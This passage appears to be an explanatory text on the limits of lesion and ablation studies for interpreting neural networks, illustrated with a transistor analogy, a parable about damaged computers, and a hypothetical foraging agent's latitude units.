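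If disabling a transistor prevents only one game from starting, the transistor could be specific to that game, or it could be part of a circuit for adding numbers that the other games don't use while starting. In the second case, the lesion result would be correct and repeatable, but it would be wrong to describe the transistor as a component for that game. Measuring its tuning might not help, since its activity would also vary with whatever the game was doing.

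*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same point with a parable. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with a faulty display have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how the card produces an image.

Testing more parts one at a time doesn't necessarily solve this. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* points out that local damage can affect distant parts of a network, even without a direct connection, so lesions can have their own confounds. In the forager, ablating a hunger unit might change the agent's route and so disturb its latitude units.

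The objection is strongest against a search that begins without a hypothesis about the computation. A lesion map can't supply a hypothesis, but it can rule some out. The neuropsychologist has learned that a working hard disk isn't enough to produce a display, and now knows to examine the card to explain the image. Bush and colleagues went further because they began with a proposal about what a Sokoban plan would consist of, and used it to predict which route the altered agent would take.

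If ablating unit 137 caused north–south errors on return trips and no other errors, that would rule out the unit serving only the position head. It would not show whether the network computes latitude by adding up the agent's moves, by recognizing landmarks, or in some other way. The researcher could test this by hiding the landmarks during a trip and checking whether the unit's activity still tracks the agent's latitude as it moves north.
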